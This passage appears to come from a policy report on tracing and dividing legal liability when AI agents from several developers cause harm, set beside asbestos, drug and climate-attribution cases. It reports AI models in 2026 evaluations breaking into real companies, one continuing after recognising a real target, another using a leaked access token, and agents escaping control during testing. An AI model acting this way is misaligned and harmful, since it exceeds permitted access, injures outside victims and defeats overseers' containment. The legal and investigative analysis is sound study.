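OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet through a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluator, and broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they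 had no internet access, and neither it nor Irregular knew that this was false. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

On 5 August, Meta disclosed a similar case in which one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that an error by its testing partner, again Irregular, had given the model internet access. In a letter about the incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) still questioned Meta's own containment, its monitoring and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Anthropic accepted more of the blame for its incidents. It wrote that it and Irregular could both have prevented them, and that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

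In Anthropic's case, Irregular controlled the network connection, while Anthropic controlled the model and had switched off safeguards that it says would have blocked the attacks. Either company could have read the logs sooner. Both are therefore causes under the but-for test. Differences in the models' behaviour provide some evidence about the developer's part. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued, while a newer test model concluded the same about its own target and stopped. Both had the same kind of open connection, so the misconfiguration cannot explain the difference, although Anthropic rightly warns that three incidents are not a controlled experiment.

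The parties disagree on how to count the incidents. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* reports Irregular's argument that the public cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one evaluation scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. Irregular's claim is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents arose in a different scenario. A register of incidents might contain a single entry under Irregular's name if it counted root causes, but would contain several entries across three developers if it counted victims.

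One minor incident that summer did involve agents from two developers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models from OpenAI and another lab, and had deliberately given them internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that the other lab's agent left an access token for GitHub, a code-sharing site, in public view, and that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found and used it. The institute says that its investigation found no harm. It could trace the token because it was running both agents. From its own logs, OpenAI would have seen only a token of unknown origin, and the other lab would have seen only that its agent had left one behind.

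### What investigators would need

Agent identifiers would help with the problem that Hugging Face faced. In the flash crash, every order belonged to an account. Similarly, each request that an agent sends to a website or another agent could carry a signed label identifying the developer, the model version and the company running the agent. This would work best for ordinary agents that interfere with each other by accident, for instance by flooding a shared queue. An agent that breaks in with stolen credentials has a strong reason to drop the label. Websites could refuse unlabelled requests, but only if they could reliably tell agents from people.

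Matching logs from different companies also requires synchronised clocks, a common format and an agreed period for keeping records. It may be enough for each company to record what its agents exchange with other companies' systems and to match these records after an incident, rather than pool all its logs.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted its research prototype and restricted access to it, so the model still exists. With preserved models, investigators could in principle rerun an incident many times, replace one developer's agent with a safe one in some of the runs, and compare how often the harm occurs. Repeating this for every group of developers would give the group risks needed to calculate a Shapley value. Investigators would also have to rebuild the websites, users and other agents involved, which is realistic for a contained evaluation but not for an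 economy. The models' own explanations are weaker evidence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that an AI system can give a plausible account of its reasoning that need not be true.

The events of July 2026 are a good argument for incident reporting, which some AI laws now require. OpenAI published its disclosure on 21 July, and Anthropic began its review two days later. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI of a further incident on 29 July. Within about a week, one company's report had led to the discovery of break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April.

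Finally, an investigator has to see several companies' records at once. METR came closest. It and the research group Redwood Research investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and METR discussed with Anthropic a review that would include access to all the transcripts. But METR depends on the companies' invitations, whereas the CFTC and the SEC could demand data from everyone. Irregular had also worked with three competing developers, but it had its own conduct to defend. Woodward complained that nothing in Irregular's account was "falsifiable by an outside reader". By contrast, AISI named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it detected them, and promised an independent review.

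### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Logs contain private data, passwords and working instructions for attacks. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the victims, and Hugging Face was glad to have done its analysis on its own computers, where no credentials could leak. A central archive of logs would attract thieves. A safer arrangement would leave the logs with the companies, forbid the companies to delete anything after an incident, and let the investigator search the logs on the companies' premises. But a company could remove incriminating entries before anyone knew there had been an incident. To reduce that risk, it could regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of its logs with a third party. The fingerprint would expose later changes to the logs without revealing their contents.

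Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* suggests that these are the main reason knowledge of risks stays with individual firms in the supply chain. Rival developers would be even less willing to show each other their logs, which could reveal unreleased models and provide evidence for lawsuits. An investigator could keep such details confidential, but they might still become public. After the flash crash, regulators left Waddell & Reed's name out of their report, but journalists published it anyway.

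The cost of analysis is becoming less of an obstacle. Anthropic found its three incidents among 141,006 runs within about a day of starting to look, and Hugging Face needed only hours. But Hugging Face's first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried refused to process the attack data, so investigators would need models that will process it. Storage may be the larger expense, because companies would have to keep records of billions of harmless exchanges in case a few mattered. Limiting the duty to critical systems, such as payment networks and power grids, would reduce the cost but would have missed all the July 2026 incidents, which began in tests.

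A more basic objection is that tracing comes too late. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that supervision after the event no longer manages risk effectively when AI systems act autonomously. That is clearly true of a catastrophe, but less true of the small failures that precede one. For example, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it first saw signs of a problem.

### Harms that leave no useful log

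Investigators could trace a harmful interaction between agents with good logs, because computers record the messages and actions that make up the harm. If models from several companies fail in the same way, the logs would show the identical errors but not their origin. To find a common dataset or component, investigators would also need the companies' training records and the preserved models.

The effect of a race between developers is harder to trace. A log can show that a developer ran an evaluation without its usual monitoring, or released a model after two weeks of testing instead of six, but not whether fear of a rival was the reason. Any written evidence of that would be in emails, budgets and board minutes, and executives who cut a test short would probably give several reasons. After the Hugging Face breach, Jeffrey Ladish of the research organisation Palisade Research told Reuters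 that the incident should raise questions about how much AI companies will invest in burdensome security while they race each other, but investigators can't answer those questions from the attack logs.

If harm accumulates slowly, investigators would have no failed transaction or alarm to start from. The records of a firm that replaced its accounts department with AI would show a purchase, an installation and lower costs. Statisticians could combine millions of such records to measure how far AI had replaced human workers. They could also count how many firms had bought from each developer, but not how many of those firms would have bought a rival's product if that developer's had not been available.

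## How do courts divide liability when many parties contributed to one harm?

Courts have to decide who pays even when investigators cannot fully explain a disaster. Most claims for AI harm would fall under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries. A victim who alleges negligence must normally prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Judges have relaxed the rules on causation for a few groups of victims who could not have met them, and in some of those cases the defendants were in a position similar to that of AI developers.

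### When one defendant is bankrupt

Suppose three developers are liable for a loss of $100 million, and a court puts their responsibility at 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C. Under proportional liability, each pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victims may collect the whole sum from any one of the three, which can then claim contributions from the others. The two rules lead to the same payments if everyone is solvent, but not if A has no money:

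| Who bears the loss | All can pay | A is bankrupt, joint and several | A is bankrupt, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50m | $0 | $0 |
| B | $30m | $60m | $30m |
| C | $20m | $40m | $20m |
| The victims | $0 | $0 | $50m |

If one defendant can't pay, joint and several liability makes the other wrongdoers cover its share, while proportional liability leaves the victims with the loss. The first rule seems fairer to victims who did nothing wrong, but if B went bankrupt too, C would owe $100 million despite bearing only a fifth of the responsibility. Some American states have compromised. Since 1986, California has held defendants jointly liable for a victim's economic losses but liable only for their own shares of the damages for pain and suffering.

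Under joint and several liability, victims don't need to prove each developer's share of the harm, which is a great advantage if nobody can measure the shares. A developer that pays the victims still needs to establish those shares to claim contributions from the others, so the dispute moves to a second lawsuit between companies that have money and records. Neither rule can fully compensate victims if the loss exceeds everything the defendants own.

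Ordinary law can already handle some of these cases. If a clash between A's and B's agents causes a disaster, each developer is a but-for cause of the same indivisible loss, and a court that found both careless could hold each liable for all of it. The special doctrines matter when a victim cannot prove which developer caused the harm, or when the harm would have happened even without any one developer's contribution.

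### Two hunters

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of their companion, Charles Summers, from 75 yards away. One pellet hit his eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. Each hunter was only 50% likely to have fired it, so Summers could have lost against both under the usual more-likely-than-not standard. Because both hunters had been negligent, the Supreme Court of California shifted the burden of proof to them, making each liable for the whole injury unless he could show that he had not caused it.

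This rule, called alternative liability, applies only if every possible culprit is in court and all of them were careless. The first condition is realistic for frontier AI because the industry is small, but the second is harder to meet. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face couldn't tell whose model had attacked it. If OpenAI had never come forward, Hugging Face couldn't have used this rule to sue every developer with a capable model, because most of them had done nothing wrong in the matter.

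Alternative liability is also of little use when all the contributors are known, as in the disaster that any one of them would have been enough to cause. A rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, fits that case better. If two forces are each enough to cause the harm, a jury may treat a negligent one as a "substantial factor" and so as a legal cause.

### Two hundred drug makers

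Between 1941 and 1971, American companies sold DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the daughters of women who took it, but only after at least 10 or 12 years, when few could still find out which company had made their mothers' pills. One of these daughters sued in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which the Supreme Court of California decided. About 200 companies had made DES, but only five were before the court. The company that made her mother's pills might well have been absent, so the hunters' rule did not fit.

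The court created market-share liability instead. If a victim sues companies that together sold a substantial share of the drug, each must pay a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills. A company with 30% of the market would owe $300,000 of a $1 million judgment. The Supreme Court of California decided in 1985 that 10% of the market was not a substantial share. In 1988 it confirmed that liability under this rule is proportional, so a victim who sues companies with 70% of the market recovers at most 70% of the damages.

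The majority argued mainly that each company would end up paying for roughly the harm its own pills had done. A company with 30% of the market pays 30% of the damages to many women it never harmed, but it also pays only 30% to the women it did harm. With thousands of victims, these errors roughly cancel out, but they would not after a single AI catastrophe.

Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay even though it had very probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. Several state courts agreed. Missouri's supreme court rejected the doctrine in 1984, partly because the real wrongdoer might not be among the defendants. Iowa's rejected it in 1986 because it considered such a change a matter for the legislature. Illinois's decided in 1990 that the doctrine departed too far from the requirement of causation and that reliable market data did not exist. New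 York's highest court adopted a version of the doctrine in 1989. It used national market shares and held a company liable even if it could prove that it had not made the pills that caused the plaintiff's injury.

Courts have also refused to apply the market-share rule to products that differ in how dangerous they are. Ohio's supreme court rejected it for asbestos products in 1987, and Pennsylvania's did so for lead paint in 1997. The same objection applies to AI, because two equally popular models can have very different flaws and safeguards, whereas every DES pill followed one published formula. Market share can also be a poor guide to causation, as it was in Napel and Welter's cartel example. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased, so it had no market share.

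Market-share liability would suit AI best if several developers built the same faulty component into their models, the fault injured many people separately, and nobody could tell which model had injured each person. Such cases are possible, but they are a small part of the danger from AI.

### Asbestos and added risk

Mesothelioma is a fatal cancer that asbestos usually causes. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, considered the cases of workers who had developed it after breathing dust at more than one negligent employer's workplace. Medical science could not show whose dust had started the disease. The Lords held that a worker could recover damages from an employer whose negligence had materially increased the risk. Each such employer could be liable for the full amount.

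In *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the House of Lords considered how to divide damages. Mr Barker had breathed asbestos while working for two companies, one of which later became insolvent, and while working for himself. The Lords decided by four to one that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had contributed, according to CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims*. Victims would therefore have lost the shares owed by insolvent employers. Parliament responded within three months by restoring full liability, but only for mesothelioma.

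The difference between the two rules can be large. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court upheld a claim against an employer that had raised a worker's risk by 18% above the level from asbestos in the general environment. The employer's dust accounted for about 15% of her total risk (0.18 ÷ 1.18), but the statute made the employer liable for all of the damages.

Of these cases, *Barker* comes closest to dividing damages by marginal risk. Its approach requires a measure of each defendant's contribution. Asbestos has a reasonable one, because the risk rises with the duration and intensity of exposure, but AI has no comparable measure. In the any-one-suffices case, the last-in contributions are also all zero, so a court could not use them to divide the damages.

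In *Barker*, Lord Hoffmann further limited the rule to cases where the competing causes operated in the same way. It might apply if three companies' models shared the same flaw. It probably wouldn't apply if a hospital's systems failed and the failure could have been caused by either an attack by one company's agent or an ordinary fault in another's scheduling model.

Williams and colleagues illustrate their warning about legal liability with the example of a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma. Each mining company can argue that the other four mines would have made the worker ill anyway, but some courts would still hold each company liable.

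Unlike in *Fairchild*, everybody in this invented case knows how the disease arose. Even so, none of the five mines counts as a cause under the but-for test. The older wording of the "substantial factor" rule doesn't fit either, since no mine's dust is enough on its own. The newest version of the Restatement covers such cases in a comment that resembles the NESS test. Each mine counts as a cause because it was a necessary part of a sufficient pair. A court could apply the same reasoning to five developers if any two of their models were enough for a disaster. But the mines had all failed to protect the worker, whereas releasing an AI model is not wrongful in itself.

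### A race without an agreement

When two drivers race on a public road and one of them hits a pedestrian, courts have held both liable under a doctrine called concert of action. This doctrine may be hard to apply to a race between AI developers. It requires either a common plan, which can be tacit, or that one party knew of the other's wrongdoing and gave it substantial help or encouragement. Two AI companies that each cut their testing for fear of the other may have no contact. Releasing a product puts pressure on rivals, but few judges would call that encouragement.

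The DES plaintiffs also alleged concert of action, because the drug companies had relied on each other's tests and copied each other's marketing. The Supreme Court of California rejected this argument. It considered such imitation common in industry and feared that accepting the argument could make almost any manufacturer liable for its whole industry's defective products.

In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal trial judge considered the claims of thirteen children hurt by blasting caps in 12 separate explosions. The six defendants made nearly all the caps in the United States, put no warnings on individual caps and had left some safety work to their trade association. The judge reasoned that they might jointly control the risk. If the plaintiffs could show that the caps probably came from one of the six, each company would have to prove that it had not made them. He thought this could be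 fair for an industry of five or ten producers, but not for one with countless small producers. The California court declined to extend the idea to 200 drug companies that had not delegated safety work to a trade association.

There are few frontier AI developers, and they have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Williams and colleagues note that the Forum has suggested harmonising how companies use marginal risk. If the developers let such a body set their testing standards, and the standards ignored interactions between different companies' agents, *Hall* would be a useful precedent for suing them together. It is a weak precedent, though, and relying on it could discourage rivals from cooperating on safety.

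### When every firm met the industry norm

Even if causation is settled, a victim cannot get compensation for negligence unless a developer was careless, which usually means failing to take reasonable care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains that following industry practice is not a complete defence, because the whole industry may take too few precautions. In the classic American example, the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges. The court held the owners liable even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

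In practice, the industry norm protects developers well. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that a company that does the standard testing and training is unlikely to be liable for misuse of its model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards would probably fail. The victim has to identify a well-established precaution that the company omitted and that would have prevented the injury. According to Choi, reasonable care also doesn't require developers to adopt cutting-edge research that few people use yet. Methods for testing one company's agents with another's are still at that stage.

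Choi discusses customary care, a more lenient standard that courts apply to doctors because experts disagree about good practice. He thinks it may suit AI better while practices are changing fast. But it would be dangerous in a race between companies, because if each relaxed its precautions to match the others, the standard would fall and they would all still meet it.

Overdetermination can also affect the question of fault. Under Judge Learned Hand's formula, omitting a precaution is careless if the precaution would have cost less than the expected loss it would have prevented. Suppose a $50 million precaution would make a developer's model harmless, and a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. In the joint-failure case, A's precaution would lower the risk by seven percentage points, which is worth $7 billion, so omitting it is plainly careless. In the any-one-suffices case, the same precaution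 is worth nothing if B and C leave their models as they are, and $10 billion if they take it too. A judge who assessed each developer by taking the others' carelessness as given would therefore find that nobody was careless. The better approach is to assume that the others behave properly, since a company shouldn't be excused because others were careless too.

Some reforms would make fault easier to prove. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a malfunction doctrine like the one for defective products, under which a jury may infer a defect from the way a product failed. That would help when a model breaks into a hospital's systems, but less when two models behaved acceptably on their own and failed together. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2026), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, suggest presuming that everyone involved is liable unless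 they prove they owed no duty of care, and making more use of partial liability. They start from the cooperation between those who develop, deploy and use a technology, which is missing between rivals in a race.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*. They may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else, such as a rival developer, was at fault.

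### Liability without fault

A company that blasts rock with dynamite is liable if debris hits a house, even if it took every precaution, because blasting remains dangerous however carefully it is done. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues for extending this strict liability to advanced AI and holding the company that hosts a model jointly liable with the user. Juries would then no longer have to decide what counts as reasonable care in frontier research. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, compares AI companies to keepers of wild animals. He points out that a victim who has to prove negligence depends on evidence held by the developer, and that even developers can't verify whether a model is aligned.

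Strict liability removes the dispute about fault, including the problem of industry norms. It also gives a developer a reason to run fewer agents as well as to run them carefully, which matters because harm from interactions can grow faster than the number of agents. But a victim must still prove causation. This is easy in the joint-failure case, so strict liability would help a great deal there. In the any-one-suffices case, the victim would still need one of the exceptions to the but-for test.

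Courts also might not accept the label. Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally reserved it for physical dangers, not for stolen data or financial losses. American courts also consider whether an activity is in common use, which would count against strict liability for everyday chatbots but less so for training frontier models. Fear of discouraging useful products has influenced judges too. In its 1988 decision on DES, the Supreme Court of California refused to impose strict liability for the design of prescription drugs, partly because patients might have to wait longer or pay more for new ones.

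Choi has a different objection, which is that strict liability is supposed to make the party with the best information use it to prevent harm. If AI developers don't know how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability works only as a penalty. The penalty would still discourage some dangerous activity, which may be what people worried about a catastrophe want.

### Hilbert's five layers

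Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposed a way to organise these questions in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes five layers of human choice behind an AI system:

1. The objective that the developer sets for it.
2. Its training and alignment, including the choice of data.
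3. Its deployment, including permissions and safeguards.
4. The user's instructions.
5. Continuing care, such as monitoring and repairs.

Under Hilbert's proposal, a court would decide at each layer whose decision was involved, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility. He doesn't offer a formula for each party's percentage. He also proposes that when foreseeable harm occurs, companies might have to show they took adequate care.

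The framework mainly orders responsibility along one system's chain, from its developer to its user. If a clash between two developers' agents causes a loss, a court could apply the five layers to each chain and find every decision reasonable. It would still have no rule for dividing the loss between the developers.

Hilbert's comparison with Superfund, the US law on cleaning up hazardous waste, is more useful for rival developers. One polluter may have to pay for a whole site if the harm can't be divided, but courts sometimes accept rough divisions. In a 2009 case about a contaminated site in California, the US Supreme Court approved a 9% share for two railway companies that had owned part of it. The trial judge had multiplied their share of the land (19%), the share of the time it was in use (45%) and the share of the contamination from the relevant chemicals (two thirds). He then increased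 the result, about 6%, by half to allow for errors. A judge could do similar arithmetic with AI developers' shares of agents or traffic, but land and chemicals are much easier to measure than a developer's contribution to a race.

### The American lawsuits of late 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face led to a series of legal actions against OpenAI. The September events below are from The Indian Express, except for the remedy sought in the second:

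- **28 September:** Florida's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI temporarily from developing new models without safety measures approved by an outside group.
- **29 September:** A nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition law. It wants a court order to prevent further hacking by the company's agents, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.
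- **30 September:** A Federal Trade Commission investigation into possible liability for harm to consumers became public.
- **16 November:** California's attorney general sued OpenAI for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community.

According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California alleges that about 700 agents took part in the attack and that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state wants changes to OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If 80 incidents counted as 80 violations, the two named OpenAI entities would together owe at most $400,000 in penalties, so the other demands matter more. No court had ruled on the claims when California filed the suit.

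None of these actions concerns harm from several developers' combined conduct, and neither do the best-known private suits. In those suits, families blame OpenAI or Character.AI, a chatbot company, for suicides, and a widow claims ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University. The California complaint lists 100 unnamed defendants, but this is a standard way to leave room for adding parties later.

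An OpenAI spokesperson said California's suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This is a weak defence, because similar misconduct by others doesn't excuse a defendant. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models, but even if California sued all three companies, the case would mostly involve separate incidents with separate victims.

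Public nuisance may still be the most promising basis for a claim against several developers. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the joint liability of three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of its dangers. The state's lawyers did not have to show whose paint was in which house. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Other courts are less receptive. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court reversed a public nuisance judgment against an opioid manufacturer because it considered the doctrine unsuitable for lawful products. To use the California precedent against AI developers, a state would have to show that each developer's conduct was a substantial factor in the same public harm.

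## What does the attribution of climate damage to oil companies show?

Anyone who sues an oil company over climate change has to link that company to a harm with millions of contributors. Scientists have been gathering evidence for such links for more than a decade, and their work is the most developed attempt to assign shares of a diffuse harm to individual companies. They count a company's emissions, calculate the warming these caused, and estimate how much that warming worsened a hazard such as a heatwave and what the additional damage cost.

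### Counting each company's carbon

Heede (2013), in *Tracing anthropogenic carbon dioxide and methane emissions*, counted the emissions of 90 large producers of oil, gas, coal and cement. Fifty were investor-owned companies, 31 were state-owned companies, and nine were current or former centrally planned states. Heede collected production figures from annual reports, stock-market filings and company histories, the oldest from 1854. For fossil fuels, the calculation is roughly:

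emissions = (fuel produced − fuel that nobody burns) × carbon content + operating emissions

About 8% of oil goes into products such as road surfacing and petrochemicals, which store its carbon. Operating emissions include methane leaks and the gas that companies burn off at oil wells.

The total was 914 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, or 63% of the world's industrial emissions of CO2 and methane between 1751 and 2010. Chevron had the largest share of any company (3.52%), followed by ExxonMobil (3.22%) and Saudi Aramco (3.17%). For 1980–2010, Heede's figures for each fuel were within about 3% of an independent global estimate. If one company had bought another, he assigned the earlier emissions of both to the surviving company. Because tonnes add up, a merger can't change a third company's share, whereas it can with Shapley values.

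InfluenceMap, a think tank, now updates the database every year. According to Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies*, 32 companies were behind half of global emissions in 2024, down from 38 five years earlier.

### From emissions to economic loss

Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the economic losses from extreme heat that 111 of these companies caused between 1991 and 2020. They used a "leave-one-out" simulation, which compares the actual world with one that lacks a single company's emissions:

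1. **Warming.** A simplified climate model calculates global temperature with everyone's emissions, then without the company's. Callahan and Mankin ran it with 1,001 different sets of parameters. Chevron's emissions accounted for about 0.025 °C of the more than 1 °C of warming by 2020.
2. **Extreme heat.** Eighty simulations from larger climate models give the effect of global warming on the five hottest days of the year in each region.
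3. **Income.** Past data on heat and economic growth give the loss. In tropical regions, one additional degree on those five days cuts growth by more than one percentage point. Economies recover within about three years, so the calculation assumes no permanent damage.

| Emissions removed | Loss avoided, 1991–2020 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
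| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |
| All 111 companies | $28 trillion | $12–49 trillion |

The top of each range is at least four times the bottom, which leaves a lot of uncertainty about how much each company would owe. But even the 99% ranges for these five companies exclude zero. The estimates for single events are less certain. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, the central estimate of the losses caused by Chevron's emissions is $2.8 billion, but the 90% range runs from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. A court would therefore have much weaker evidence about one disaster than about thirty years of heat.

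The losses attributed to the five companies one at a time sum to $9.4 trillion, close to the roughly $9 trillion avoided by removing all five at once. Leave-one-out results are last-in contributions, and their sum can be far from the joint total. The two nearly match here because total heat losses rise almost in a straight line with emissions. Each additional percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion, more or less regardless of who else has emitted.

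The simulation removes a company's emissions and leaves the rest of the economy unchanged. If Chevron had never produced any oil, its rivals would presumably have sold more. Callahan and Mankin don't try to predict this. They point out that their counterfactual could equally describe a company that produced the fuel but prevented or removed the emissions.

### When the order of removal matters

The effect on the probability of a heatwave is much less linear. *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors* (Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues, 2025) examined the 213 heatwaves that passed its statistical tests, out of 226 that a disaster database listed for 2000–2023. For each one, it estimated how global warming had changed the probability of such heat since 1850–1900, then divided the change among 180 producers and all other causes.

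Climate change made the median heatwave about 20 times more likely in the 2000s and about 200 times more likely in the 2010s. The 180 producers accounted for about half of the increase in temperature during the heatwaves. The temperature estimates are far more precise than the probability estimates. Climate change made the 2021 heatwave in the northwestern United States 3.1 °C hotter, with a 95% range of 1.4 to 5.1 °C. It made the same heatwave more than 10,000 times more likely on the central estimate, but the lower bound is seven times. Scientific American attributes much of the uncertainty to the rarity of the most extreme heatwaves.

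The order of removal matters because the chance of passing a high temperature can rise at an increasing rate as the climate warms. Suppose a heatwave has a 1% chance in an unwarmed climate, a 3% chance with either of two equal emitters, A and B, and a 9% chance with both. Removing A first cuts the chance by six percentage points, and then removing B cuts it by two. In the opposite order, B accounts for six points and A for two, although their emissions are identical. If each is instead removed while the other stays, the two reductions sum to 12 points, but the emitters together added only eight.

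Quilcaille and colleagues therefore calculated each producer's effect twice, once by removing its emissions from the actual climate and once by adding them to a climate without the other contributors, and averaged the two results. In the example, this gives each emitter four points, which is also its Shapley value. With more emitters, the average only approximates the Shapley value, but the contributions added up acceptably for all but one of the heatwaves they tried, and they excluded that one.

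The study reports that even the smallest producer, the Russian coal company Elgaugol, made 16 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely, and that its emissions alone would have made these otherwise virtually impossible events possible. But the calculation divides a contribution measured partly in today's warm climate by a probability from the cooler past. Suppose a heatwave used to have a one-in-a-billion chance, and removing a small producer today would lower its chance by one in 50,000. Half of that reduction is 10,000 times the original chance. In a climate that nobody else had warmed, the same producer might have made almost no difference. A small AI developer could appear just as dangerous if somebody compared its effect in today's industry with the risk before the industry existed.

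### Lliuya v. RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house below a glacial lake in the Peruvian city of Huaraz. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, arguing that its emissions had helped melt the glaciers and so raised the risk of a flood. He asked RWE to pay 0.38% of the cost of protecting his property, or about €17,000, because the company had produced about that share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He originally claimed 0.47%, but RWE's share shrank during the ten years of litigation. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* describes the case.

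He relied on a German rule that lets property owners demand that anyone interfering with their property stop or pay to remove the interference. The rule applies regardless of fault, as CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action* explains. He lost in the first court in 2016. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm then agreed to hear evidence, and its judges travelled to Huaraz in 2022.

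On 28 May 2025 the court dismissed Lliuya's appeal but accepted most of his legal argument. It held that, on the facts he alleged, RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the danger, even though others also emitted. RWE had argued that its share was too small to matter. The judges replied that a contribution should be compared with the other contributions rather than with the total, and that RWE was a major emitter by that standard.

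The claim failed because the danger to Lliuya's house was too small. The court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching it at 1% over the next 30 years. Lliuya's side wanted to multiply that figure by two to four to allow for further warming, but the judges found the result would still be below 5%, which was too low.

Columbia Law School calls the findings on liability groundbreaking. *A German Court Goes Green* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, is more sceptical because the findings were *obiter dicta*, remarks that the court did not need for its decision and that don't bind other courts. The judges also never had to decide whether the evidence proved RWE's part in the flood risk, so the case shows little about how well attribution science would hold up at trial.

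### American suits and cost-recovery laws

American plaintiffs have mostly asked for much larger sums. A county in Oregon, for example, is suing several fossil fuel companies over the 2021 heatwave. But a judge dismissed New York City's case against five companies in 2018, saying courts should not make climate policy. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that no climate suit anywhere had yet led to liability damages.

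Two states have tried legislation instead. Vermont passed the first climate cost-recovery law in 2024, and New York followed in December of that year with a plan to collect $75 billion. Both laws are modeled on the federal Superfund law and let the state bill large fossil fuel companies in proportion to their emissions over a fixed period, without proving that a particular company caused a particular flood. The federal government sued both states in May 2025 to block the laws.

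### Who else is responsible for a tonne of carbon?

About 88% of the emissions in the database come from customers using the products, according to InfluenceMap. A driver who burns petrol also chose to do so and benefited from it. Heede argues that the producers have gained considerable wealth from fossil fuels and have the money and skills to help. Callahan and Mankin compare them to a drug maker that can't use its drug's benefits to excuse failing to warn patients about side effects. They add that the people who suffer most from the heat have benefited least from the fuel.

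These are good reasons to give producers some responsibility, but they don't justify giving them all of it. Assigning each tonne of emissions entirely to its producer is a convention. If customers bore half the responsibility, each company's damages would halve, but its share relative to other producers would stay the same. The relative shares are therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts.

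Double counting is a related problem. InfluenceMap counts only a producer's net output, excluding fuel bought from others, so two producers should not be assigned the same barrel. Heede admits that incomplete reporting on joint ventures leaves some uncertainty. Courts could still count the same emissions twice if one plaintiff sued the company that mined the coal and another sued the company that burned it.

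Companies also object that selling and burning fuel was lawful. The Hamm court answered that a claim under the German property rule depends on the harm, and that a public permit to run a power plant doesn't oblige a neighbour to tolerate a specific and imminent danger. This argument is less useful to plaintiffs who have to prove negligence.

The date of knowledge is the objection that most affects the amount. Rich countries used to argue that they weren't responsible for emissions before 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published its first warning. Heede points to scientific warnings from the 1960s onward, and the Hamm court held that RWE could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s. Callahan and Mankin calculated the losses from an emitter with 5% of the world's emissions for three starting dates:

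| Counting starts in | Reason | Loss, 1991–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1850 | Start of the emissions record they used | $4.2 trillion |
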